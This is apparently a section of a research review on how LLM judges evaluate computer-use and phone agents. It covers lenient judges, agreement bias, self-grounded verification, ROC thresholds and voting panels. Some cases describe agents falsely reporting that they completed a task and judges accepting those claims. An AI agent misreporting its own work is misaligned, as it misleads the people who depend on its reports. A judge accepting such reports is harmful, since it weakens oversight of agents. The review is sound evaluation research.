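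A judge can be lenient and still informative, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the hard subset. It accepted 54.5% of the failures, far more than GPT-5.5 did, but it also accepted 90.7% of the successes. The gap between those rates was 36 points, slightly wider than the 34 points for GPT-5.5. Qwen3-VL-30B had a different problem, since its acceptance rates for successes and failures on the same runs differed by only 0.3 points.

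Even the best judge on these runs, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted about 60 of the 198 failures as well as about 60 of the 86 successes, so about half of the runs it accepted had failed. Its accuracy was 69.7%, which a judge could match by rejecting every run. Sun and colleagues point this out and also report the average of the recall on successes and the recall on failures. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 69.7% and a judge that gives every run the same verdict scores 50%.

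*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, from August 2026, reports results for judges built on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 205 runs from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Both judges were 88.8% accurate, but they erred in opposite directions. Their precision and recall imply the following counts.

| Judge on 205 AndroidWorld runs | Successes wrongly rejected | Failures wrongly accepted | Total errors |
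|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5 | 18 | 23 |

The Qwen judge is the lenient one, but it still rejected about 86% of the 127 failures in this set.

The same benchmark tested whether this lean comes from the model or from the design of the judge, using five designs from earlier work. With GPT-5-mini as the model, there were 48 runs out of 931 that at least four of the five designs got wrong, and 30 of these were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78 such runs, and 71 were failures that the judges accepted. Since the designs were the same in both cases, the model must have made the difference.

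But the same model can be strict on one test and lenient on another. GPT-5-mini, which produced mostly false rejections among those persistent errors, was lenient on OSReward. It accepted 94% of the successes and rejected 80% of the failures there, but on the hard subset it accepted more than half the failures. The prompts, evidence and agents all differed between the two tests, and the results don't show which difference caused the change. The Qwen models have been more consistent. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest recall of the 12 judges on AgentRewardBench, and the Qwen3-VL models are the most lenient on OSReward.

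### Other benchmarks and newer models

Sun and colleagues also ran judges on runs from three older benchmarks and compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' scripts. On OSWorld (desktop tasks) and AndroidWorld, where most runs were successes, the typical general-purpose Qwen judge came close to answering "success" every time. On OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements across eight judges were runs that the judge accepted and the script rejected. Some of these may be good runs that the script failed to recognise, so the figure probably overstates the judges' leniency. On WebArena, where most runs were failures, some lenient judges agreed with the scripts less often than a judge that rejected everything would have.

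*VeriCUA* (October 2026) reports less extreme results. It tested a judge built on a vision-language model (one that reads both images and text) in three environments. One of them, ScienceBoard, consists of tasks in scientific software. The base rates here can be calculated from the other figures.

| Vision-language judge in *VeriCUA* | Recall | Failures accepted | Precision | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
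| AndroidWorld | 69.7% | 15.4% | 79.3% | 46% |
| OSWorld | 75.0% | 27.9% | 68.2% | 44% |
| ScienceBoard | 60.0% | 24.8% | 42.9% | 24% |

Most of the runs this judge accepted on ScienceBoard were failures, but mainly because successes were rare there. It rejected three-quarters of the failures and 40% of the successes. On OSWorld it made 56 false acceptances and 40 false rejections, a much more even split than Sun and colleagues found there.

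Some recent judges are strict. The generative judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) accepted only 35–65% of the successful runs in the paper's AgentRewardBench sample.

Models newer than those in OSReward appear mostly in narrower tests. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, GPT-6 judges reported mistakes even in most of the successful coding runs. Older OpenAI models objected less readily. The results below count an answer of "no mistake" as accepting the run.

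| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 10 | 1 of 47 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 of 10 | 1 of 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 of 10 | 11 of 47 |
| OpenAI o3 | 7 of 10 | 13 of 47 |

The GPT-6 models are close to the rejecting corner of the plot, the opposite extreme from Qwen3-VL-30B. But the comparison is loose because the prompt asked the judges to find the first mistake. This may encourage them to report one, and an agent can make a mistake, correct it and still succeed. The results therefore do not show how either GPT-6 model would answer if asked only whether the task was done. The two models also gave identical answers on 52 of the 57 runs, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

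In their robot study, Guan and colleagues compared an older and a newer Qwen model on two sets of images of the arm's final position. The older model, Qwen3-VL-8B, accepted about 21% of the failures, and the newer one, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted about 10%. The newer model is also larger, so the difference may be due to size rather than release date. Although it was less lenient overall, Qwen3.8-27B still accepted 148 of the 160 low hovers.

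## Why do judges take failed runs for successes?

A judge may accept a failed run because it relies on the agent's own account, because it tends to approve whatever it is given, or because it never receives the evidence of failure. A judge can have more than one of these problems. The problems need different remedies, and researchers have tried at least one for each.

### Relying on the agent's account

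Lù and colleagues describe four mistakes that a GPT-4o judge made on AgentRewardBench, including the cereal run. In two of the others, the judge repeated a false statement by the agent. In one, the user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row, but its reasoning described this as the item in the second row, and the judge wrote that the agent had reached the correct page. In the other, the agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. Its attempts failed, but it wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge wrote that the agent had applied the filter.

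Trust in the agent explains the remaining two mistakes less well. In the cereal run, the agent told the user only that it had found the cheapest box, and the judge made up the purchase. In the other run, the agent had to find the driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The time was on the screen, but the agent reported that the task was impossible and gave no answer, and the judge still accepted the run.

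Four examples are too few to show how common each kind of mistake is. Lù and colleagues also tested a GPT-4o mini judge with different views of the final page, and gave it the record of the agent's steps every time. The last column below uses the previous section's estimate of 295 successes and 811 failures.

| What the judge saw of the final page | Recall | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 86.1% | 20% |
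| Screenshot | 78.3% | 16% |
| Both | 81.7% | 18% |
| Neither | 73.9% | 17% |

Even without seeing the final page, the judge accepted 74% of the successes and only 17% of the failures. Most of its ability to tell them apart must have come from the record of the agent's steps. Hiding the page made the judge miss more successes but did not lead it to accept more failures.

### Which inputs change the verdict

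Sun and colleagues studied the same question with more judges. They used a strong vision-language model to sort the wrong verdicts on OSReward by type, then checked its labels by hand. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. In two-thirds of all the wrong verdicts, the judge accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete. Less often, judges missed that the agent had acted on the wrong item, or that something had gone wrong midway and left no trace in the final screens.

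One such task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appears in the terminal, but the agent's account reads as though the work were finished. In another run, the agent enters a plausible spreadsheet formula and saves the file, but the formula returns zero even though its inputs are not zero.

Sun and colleagues changed part of the input to twelve judges and reran them to find out what the verdicts depend on. They also reran some judges on the same input with random sampling to see how much verdicts vary by chance.

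| Change | Verdicts that changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different selection of screenshots | 5–7% | less than half a point |
| Agent's reasoning removed | 11.6% | −1.8 points |
| Agent's reasoning and actions removed | 22.7% | −7.2 points |
| Same input, random sampling | 6–9% | about the same |

Changing the screenshots had no more effect than chance. Removing all the text had about three times as much effect. Accuracy fell most on web tasks, where the last few screenshots often don't show what the agent typed earlier. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's text more than on the screenshots, and that this is why they are lenient.

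The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. If removing the text changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, about 15% of verdicts went from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. So the text helped judges on about twice as many runs as it misled them. Sun and colleagues do not report how many verdicts went from success to failure, so we can't tell from the experiment whether judges become less lenient without the text. The comparison with screenshots is also uneven, because one test removed all the text while the others always left at least one screenshot.

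On the hard subset, judges were worse at catching failures where the agent misread the screen or carried out an action wrongly than failures where its plan was faulty. A faulty plan is visible in the agent's text, but a misread number usually isn't, because the agent writes a wrong number as confidently as a right one.

### Training a judge on false successes

To fix this, Sun and colleagues retrained the judge and left the agent's text in place. They built two judges, called OS-Shepherd, from Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters.

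The first stage needed far more labeled runs than people could provide, so the researchers had several strong judges label each run. They kept a run only if the judges agreed almost unanimously and none of the strongest ones dissented. About 85% of the runs met this standard, which left 96,600 training examples, each with a verdict and a written explanation. The Qwen models learned to imitate these examples.

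The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes (failed runs that the agent reported as completed). The researchers chose runs that the judge got wrong in its standard answer but sometimes got right when they sampled several answers. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for an answer in the wrong format.

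| Judge | Recall, full set | Specificity, full set | Recall, hard subset | Specificity, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 60.1% |

The smaller model improved the most. Before training, it accepted successes in the hard subset only 12 percentage points more often than failures, and afterwards the gap was 24 points. It also became much stricter, with recall on those runs falling by 31 points and specificity rising by 43. Sun and colleagues found that the first stage of training produced most of the improvement in accuracy. The second mainly lowered recall and raised specificity, without making the judge better at distinguishing successes from failures.

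OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more failures than general-purpose Qwen judges did on runs from OSWorld and AndroidWorld, which neither stage had used. But the average of its recall and specificity stayed about the same across the three outside benchmarks, so there too the main change was greater strictness. The added strictness can still be useful, especially since running the model over all of OSReward costs about $1.36, compared with $45 for GPT-5.5.

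A weakness of this method is that its labels come from other judges. Sun and colleagues found that strong judges tend to misjudge the same hard runs. If they all accept a failed run, it passes the agreement test and enters the training data as a success.

OS-Shepherd reads the same kind of record as the untrained Qwen models, including the agent's claims of success, but labels far fewer failed runs as successes. Reading the agent's account therefore does not force a judge to be as lenient as those models were.

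### A general tendency to approve

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) propose a broader cause, which they call agreement bias. They argue that models tend to approve an agent's behavior even when they can describe what correct behavior would look like.

The researchers tested judges on about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena and OSWorld. The gold labels came from the benchmarks' scripts, after the researchers repaired errors in the VisualWebArena ones. On separate runs with human labels, the repaired scripts' results matched the human labels 98% of the time. Each judge received the whole run as a series of screenshots and actions, and labeled it a success, partial success or failure. The researchers counted partial success as failure.

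Every model tested had higher recall than specificity. Recall was at least 90% in 10 of the 14 configurations. The table shows five of the configurations, along with results for the two-step method described below.

| Judge | Recall | Specificity | Recall, two steps | Specificity, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
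| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

Leniency of any cause produces high recall and low specificity, so these figures alone don't establish a tendency to agree. Andrade and colleagues therefore tested whether the set-up was responsible by writing 28 versions of the scoring instructions, with different scales, reworded labels and the criteria in different orders. On average across these versions, the judge labeled 70% of runs as successes, though only 57% had succeeded. It rarely chose "uncertain" when that was an option. On one scale from 1 to 10, it gave 74% of runs a score at the very top. The standard prompt already told the judge not to assume that the agent's work was correct or incorrect.

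Other changes helped little. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a web search tool lowered its specificity on VisualWebArena from 47% to 44%. Letting it reason at length before answering raised its specificity across both benchmarks from 55% to 64%, but it reached 76% with the two-step method.

The judges also don't seem to be simply favoring agents built on the same model. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected only 47% of the failures of an agent built on itself, compared with 63% for an agent built on GPT-4o, but the older Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar difference, rejecting 28% and 42%. GPT-4.1 mini, which comes from another company, rejected only 31% of the Gemini 2.5 agent's failures. The Gemini 2.5 agent succeeded more often than the GPT-4o one, so its failures were probably harder to spot.

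### Describing success before judging

Andrade and colleagues noticed that judges could often describe how to do a task properly and still approve a run that had not done it that way. Their remedy, self-grounded verification, makes the model write the description first:

1. The model sees the task and the first screenshot, but nothing the agent did. It describes how people usually complete such a task.
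2. In a separate call, the model sees the whole run together with its own description. It explains its reasoning and gives a verdict.

In one failed run, the agent was supposed to buy the cheapest product of some kind. It searched for the product, added an item to the cart and stopped without comparing prices or checking out. An ordinary judge approved the run and gave reasons. With the two-step method, the judge pointed out that the agent had not compared prices, and rejected the run.

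Andrade and colleagues compared four versions of the judge, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena, and found that separating the two calls mattered more than writing the description.

| Version | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 90% | 47% |
| Description and verdict in one call | 90% | 49% |
| Two calls with the ordinary prompts | 85% | 67% |
| Two calls with a special prompt for the description | 84% | 71% |

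When the model can already see the run, it tends to write a description of success that fits what the agent did, which leaves it no grounds for marking the run a failure. Rosset and colleagues found the same problem when building the Universal Verifier. If a model wrote the criteria and scored the run in one call, it adapted the criteria to the agent's behavior. The same model with the same knowledge judged differently depending on when it saw the run, which is the best evidence that agreement bias is more than a name for leniency.

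The method also makes the judge better at telling successes from failures, not just stricter. In the table above, the gap between the share of successes accepted and the share of failures accepted grew from 37 to 55 percentage points. On VisualWebArena runs from AgentRewardBench, which have human labels, the method raised precision from 73% to 80%.

The method still lowers recall somewhat, but the figures probably overstate the loss. For example, an agent asked for the cheapest product may buy the first search result, which happens to be the cheapest. The two-step judge rejects this run because the agent never checked the price. The rejection counts as an error because the benchmark's script checks only the purchase and accepts the run. Whether it should count depends on the rules for gold labels. OSReward's annotators would have failed an agent that gave a correct answer without checking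 it.

In other cases the judge was too demanding. One agent searched for an item and gave the right answer, but the judge rejected the answer because the agent hadn't opened the item's page, even though the information was already on the screen.

### Judging without the agent's reasoning

Judges can't be lenient only because they accept the agent's explanations, since Andrade and colleagues' judges were lenient even though they were not given the agent's reasoning.

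This test is incomplete because the judges still saw the agent's actions, including any text it typed and its final answer. The prompt also explained that an agent stops when it believes the task is complete, so even a bare stop action amounted to a claim of success. In a similar version of Sun and colleagues' experiment, which removed the reasoning but kept the actions, only 11.6% of verdicts changed.

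The robot experiment by Guan and colleagues is closer to a clean test, because their judge read nothing written by an agent. It accepted most of the low hovers, where the tray's rim could hide the gap under the cube, so judges can make this mistake without a misleading account from the agent. But it rejected every high hover, where the gap was visible. A general tendency to approve would not produce such a sharp difference, so the hidden evidence mattered most here.

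### Human feedback as a possible origin

Andrade and colleagues suggest that agreement bias may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. If people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, the model may learn to agree. Lù and colleagues similarly note that their judges easily went along with an agent's faulty reasoning, as earlier research had found language models do in general.

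This remains a hypothesis because both groups base it on earlier research, not on an experiment with judges. A direct test would have one model judge the same runs before and after feedback training. Another reason for caution is that GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lean toward rejecting runs on OSReward, even though their developers also use human feedback. If such training makes judges lenient, other parts of a model's training can evidently outweigh that effect.

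Andrade and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that a model may fail to use a fact it has learned, depending on how the prompt presents the subject. The two-step method fits this explanation at least as well, because its first step prompts the model for the facts it has learned, before the run can affect its answer.

### Evidence that the judge never sees

Many judges see only the last few screenshots, but in a long run the decisive one may come much earlier. When Sun and colleagues tested eight judges on OSWorld, the share of failed runs they accepted as successes rose from 20% to 37% once runs went past 16 steps. The researchers say this is because five final screenshots can't confirm that an agent completed a long task.

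Andrade and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark. Their judges, which saw every screenshot, rejected 41% of failed runs of up to ten steps and 89% of failed runs of more than 30 steps. The extra screenshots may not explain the difference, because the agents were also different. Andrade and colleagues' agent succeeded in only 2% of its longest runs, and many of the rest failed in obvious ways, such as repeatedly opening irrelevant applications or deleting files.

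Sun and colleagues also varied the number of final screenshots from one to 16 on OSReward. Accuracy showed no clear trend, so adding screenshots doesn't seem to help much. Rosset and colleagues' explanation is that a model given many screenshots at once has trouble finding the one that matters, and they designed the Universal Verifier to look for it.

Some of the criteria the verifier writes from the task alone are conditional. If a user asks for organic blueberries, with ordinary ones as a fallback, the criterion for ordinary blueberries applies only if the shop has no organic ones. The verifier then scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, so a run with 40 screenshots and five criteria gets 200 scores. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots and writes down what they show.

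The verifier scores the run twice, first from the actions alone and then with the screenshots, to catch differences between the agent's claims and the screen. Where they conflict, the screenshots take precedence. It also checks for side effects that the criteria don't cover, such as an unwanted warranty in the cart. After these steps, it decides whether the user got what they asked for.

### How well the Universal Verifier works

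Rosset and colleagues tested it on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Their own experts labeled 140 of the runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labeled the other 106. For comparison, they also tested the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge, each with its usual model and with the newer GPT-5.2.

| Judge | Model | Recall, in-house labels | Failures accepted, in-house labels | Recall, outside labels | Failures accepted, outside labels |
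|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 76% | 45% | 88% | 60% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 56% | 10% | 82% | 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 67% | 22% | 88% | 40% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 43% | 7% | 71% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

Rosset and colleagues stress that their verifier's false positive rate is close to zero, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge. The older judges were running on their usual models when they produced those figures. Just switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 cut its rate on the in-house set from 45% to 10%, so the model accounts for much of the difference.

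The judge's design also matters, independently of the model. WebVoyager became stricter with GPT-5.2 partly by rejecting more successes, which lowered its recall on the in-house set by 20 points. With the same model, the Universal Verifier accepted fewer failures and more successes than WebVoyager. On the outside set, WebJudge with GPT-5.2 can be fairly compared with the Universal Verifier because their recall was about the same. WebJudge accepted roughly 23 of the 88 failures, and the Universal Verifier accepted about seven.

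Some features of the test favor the new verifier. Its designers used the in-house runs to check their changes during development. The Browserbase annotators did not see the verifier's scores when they first labeled a run, but they did see its criteria, which may have led them to judge similarly. The outside set also contains only about 18 successes, judging by the reported accuracy, so each one changes recall by more than five points.

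These results also bear on whether the agent's own account misleads judges. WebJudge is not given the agent's final answer, while the WebVoyager judge is. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge accepted 26% of the failures in the outside set and the WebVoyager judge accepted 28%. The two judges differ in other ways, but leaving out the final answer was not enough to prevent false acceptances.

It is hard to say how much of the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from finding the right screenshots. Rosset and colleagues credit its screenshot selection when they compare it with older judges, but they also estimate, from their experience of building it, that better criteria alone produced about half of the gain in agreement with people. The verifier writes its criteria before looking at the run, which is similar to the first step of Andrade and colleagues' method, so it may be reducing agreement bias as well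 as supplying missing evidence.

A judge can also accept a failed run because it misreads the right screenshot. In one VisualWebArena run, the agent miscounted the objects in an image. Andrade and colleagues' two-step judge had the same image, made the same kind of mistake and accepted the answer.

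## How can a judge give up recall to gain precision?

A judge that accepts too many failed runs may have its threshold set too low, or it may be unable to tell failures from successes. Raising a threshold that is too low improves precision but lowers recall. But if the judge can't tell the runs apart, precision stays at the base rate of success whatever the threshold. The same limit applies when developers make a judge stricter with a new prompt or a vote.

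### The ROC curve

Suppose a judge gives each run a score from 0 to 1 and accepts those that reach a threshold. In an invented set of ten runs, the four successes score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. The six failures score 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
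| 0.55 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.88 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the judge rejects everything, to the top right corner, where it accepts everything. The judge's threshold determines its point on the curve, called its operating point.

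Every ROC curve ends in the top right corner, where both rates are 100%, so a judge's position there doesn't show why it accepts every run. The judge in the example accepts all ten runs at a threshold of 0, but at 0.55 it rejects four failures and still accepts every success. If its scores were unrelated to success, the curve would on average follow the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, and no threshold would help.

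The area under the curve measures how well the scores separate successes from failures, whatever the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the success scores higher in 21 of them, so the area is 0.875. Random scores give an area of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### Setting a threshold

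Wan and colleagues plotted this curve for their judge, SeekJudge, in which one model performs four roles. The Ground role notes which button or field each action hit, and the Condense role notes what changed on the screen. The Seek role reads these notes and can ask the Analyze role about single screenshots, for up to eight rounds. Seek then rates the run from 0 to 100 on seven scales, including how much of the task is complete and how reliable the evidence of success is. A small regression model combines the ratings into one score.

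The area under SeekJudge's curve was 0.935 on AgentRewardBench and 0.920 on OmniGUIRewardBench, whose gold labels come from scripts. It was 0.808 on CUAStepBench, which the researchers built. They had kept mainly tasks on which a version of SeekJudge built from larger models was unsure, so the lower figure is unsurprising. The same judge's area can change with the set of runs it is tested on.

Most other judges return only a yes or no, so each appears as a single point on the graph. On AgentRewardBench, all the judges in the comparison fell below SeekJudge's curve. One of them, CUAJudge, had a recall of 54%, while SeekJudge could reach 70% at the same false positive rate. On CUAStepBench, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 was above the curve, but it is a much more expensive judge.

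Choosing a point on the curve this way requires gold labels, which a developer doesn't have for new runs. In their main results, Wan and colleagues used one threshold for all benchmarks and underlying models. With an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B in all four roles, SeekJudge had a recall of 90.1% and a precision of 46.3% on AgentRewardBench. With the model they had trained, recall was 79.2% and precision 74.2%. If 26.7% of the runs were successes, as estimated earlier, the false positive rate fell from about 38% to about 10%. Recall fell by 11 points and the false positive rate by 28, so the trained model was both stricter and better at telling successes from failures.

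A threshold that works on one sample can fail on another. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested a related method in which a cheap judge passes its least confident verdicts to a stronger one. For one benchmark of written answers, the cut-off came from 78 development items that turned out to be easier than the test items. The cheap judge, Kev-4B, then sent only 16% of the test items to the stronger judge, and accuracy was 17 points below the stronger judge's own. The paper recommends setting the cut-off with a few hundred labeled examples of the kind the judge will grade.

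### Strict and lenient judges on the same runs

The same paper compared 18 judges on 292 AgentRewardBench runs. Fourteen were decision models, which return a probability without writing out their reasoning, and four were ordinary generative models. Each judge accepted a run if it gave the run at least a 50% chance of success. The counts below follow from the published percentages, which imply 92 successes and 200 failures.

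| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Recall | Precision | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX v1.5 (decision model) | 82 | 57 | 89.1% | 59.0% | 0.880 |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 81 | 43 | 88.0% | 65.3% | 0.887 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 (decision model) | 65 | 19 | 70.7% | 77.4% | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 60 | 14 | 65.2% | 81.1% | 0.918 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 58 | 17 | 63.0% | 77.3% | 0.907 |
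| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 6 | 54.3% | 89.3% | 0.933 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 4 | 34.8% | 88.9% | 0.874 |

Kev-4B had the highest F1 of the 18 judges, 75.0%, because of its threshold. Its area under the curve was not statistically distinguishable from Claude Haiku 5.5's, though it accepted 124 runs and Haiku accepted 36. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at separating successful runs from failed ones, but its F1 was only 67.6% because it rejected 42 successes. A lower threshold would probably have recovered some of them.

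Raising Kev-4B's threshold until its precision reached 81.8%, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, lowered its recall to 29.3%. At that threshold, it accepted 27 successes and 6 failures. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 50 successes when it also accepted 6 failures. The areas under these two judges' curves differ by less than 0.05, but the area averages over the whole curve, including thresholds nobody would use. A developer who needs high precision should compare judges at the strict end of the curve.

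Kev-4B flagged no side effects at a cut-off of 0.5. A lower cut-off would have let it flag some runs, but many of those flags would have been false alarms because it was poor at distinguishing runs with side effects from runs without them (its area under the curve was only 0.617).

These results show that not all judges are lenient. Each of the four generative judges accepted fewer runs than had succeeded, so each would have underestimated the agents' success rate. On the same evidence, Kev-4B and DReX v1.5 would have overestimated it. Most judges on OSReward tended to be lenient, but the set-ups differed. The judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* read only text, and a judge that can't find proof of success may give a low probability. The generative judges' strictness may therefore come partly from missing evidence and not only from the newer models.

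### Changing the prompt

A judge that returns only a yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but a different prompt can make it stricter. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team tested this on 272 desktop runs, 139 of which people had labeled as successes. With the first prompt, the model has to describe each screenshot and then decide whether the agent completed the task. The stricter prompt also requires it to identify redundant steps, the first error and better actions, so it may reject a successful run over a minor flaw.

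| Model | Recall, lenient prompt | Specificity, lenient prompt | Precision, lenient prompt | Recall, strict prompt | Specificity, strict prompt | Precision, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 92.8% | 70.7% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.5% | 66.2% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.6% | 65.2% | 70.9% | 69.1% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.8% | 49.2% | 60.8% | 50.4% | 69.2% | 63.1% |

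The team concluded that prompts mainly trade one kind of error for another. This fits GLM-4.5V, whose recall fell by 16 points while its specificity rose by 13. The smallest Qwen model lost 24 points of recall and gained only about two points of precision, because it was poor at telling successful runs from failed ones to begin with. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained almost 13 points of specificity and lost only about one point of recall, so the strict prompt made it a better judge. A prompt can change what a model checks, as self-grounded verification does, as well as how readily it labels a run a success.

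Prompts are also less predictable than thresholds. Raising a threshold cannot make a judge accept more runs, but GUI-OWL-7B, a model trained to operate computers, became slightly more lenient when given the strict prompt.

The strictest judge in the test was SE-WSM-7B, which its developers had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge agent runs. It accepted 20.1% of the successes and rejected 91.0% of the failures. Its precision was 70.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B with the lenient prompt had the same precision but found almost four times as many successes. SE-WSM-7B was also worse at distinguishing successes from failures than the model it was trained from. Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the strict prompt accepted successes 20 percentage points more often than failures, compared with 11 points for SE-WSM-7B.

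The team blames the training data, which covered only 43 tasks in the Chrome browser. Published results on AgentRewardBench, whose tasks also run in a browser, support this explanation. On that benchmark, the same judge had a recall of 72.2% and a precision of 71.2%, which implies that it accepted about 11% of the failures. On the desktop runs it accepted 9% of the failures, so its false positive rate was nearly the same, but its recall was much lower. Precision was similar on both sets only because successes were almost twice as common among the desktop runs.

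### Requiring more votes

Developers can also score a run by counting the votes to accept it across several yes-or-no verdicts, then set a threshold on the count. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, the judges' stated confidence was useless as a score, but vote counts worked. Requiring five of six votes instead of three raised precision from 90.0% to 95.1% but lowered recall from 93.3% to 67.4%.

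*CUARewardBench* combines up to three judges: Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the strict prompt, and GLM-4.5V with each of the two prompts. Under the unanimous rule, the panel accepts a run only if all three judges accept it, rejects it only if all three reject it, and otherwise gives no verdict.

| Rule | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Failures rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
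| GLM-4.5V alone, strict prompt | 107 | 22 | 32 | 111 | 0 |
| Accept only if both strict judges do | 82 | 9 | 57 | 124 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 120 | 27 | 19 | 106 | 0 |
| Unanimous three | 79 | 9 | 6 | 84 | 94 |

The unanimous panel had a precision of 89.8%, and 93.3% of the runs it rejected had truly failed (its negative predictive value). But its judges agreed on only 178 of the 272 runs (65%). The other 94 were harder, and a majority vote would have been right on only about 67% of them. A developer who discards the runs on which the judges disagree will train an agent mostly on runs that are easy to judge. The team had not tried the method in training and warns that it might throw out especially valuable examples.

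The lenient third judge doesn't help pick successful runs to imitate. The two strict judges together had a precision of 90.1% and accepted slightly more successes than the unanimous panel did. The third judge does help with rejections, because it sometimes accepts a successful run that both strict judges reject. This matters in reinforcement learning, where a wrong rejection also teaches the agent something false.

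The votes also need to come from different judges. When the team ran GLM-4.5V twice with the strict prompt and required both verdicts to be positive, precision rose by only 1.4 points and recall fell by 11.5. When the second verdict came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B instead, precision rose by 7.2 points and recall fell by 18.

### Why more judges add so little

Strong judges tend to share their mistakes, so adding judges to a majority vote doesn't raise accuracy as quickly as it would if their mistakes were independent. On OSReward, Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, at several times the cost. The majority vote in *CUARewardBench* gained about as much, reaching 83.1% accuracy against 82.0% for the best single judge. At least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict on 99% of the OSReward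 runs, but a vote can't identify which judge is correct.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation *c*, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. Verdicts on which all nine agreed were right 90.9% of the time, when independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

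Asking one model repeatedly is worse still. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two written answers several times. The correlation between a model's errors across repeats was at least 0.94 for Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on deciding whether an answer is correct, and its best three-judge panel was only 0.06 points more accurate than its best single judge.

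These last three papers tested short written items, so their exact correlations may not hold for agent runs, but the OSReward result is consistent with their findings. A stricter voting rule can make a panel more precise, but the panel will still accept failures that every member labels a success.

### Vetoes and corrected success rates

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the judges it tested accepted nearly everything. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. On feedback that people had labeled, most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid items and rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. About 92% of the feedback was valid, so their overall accuracy still looked high.

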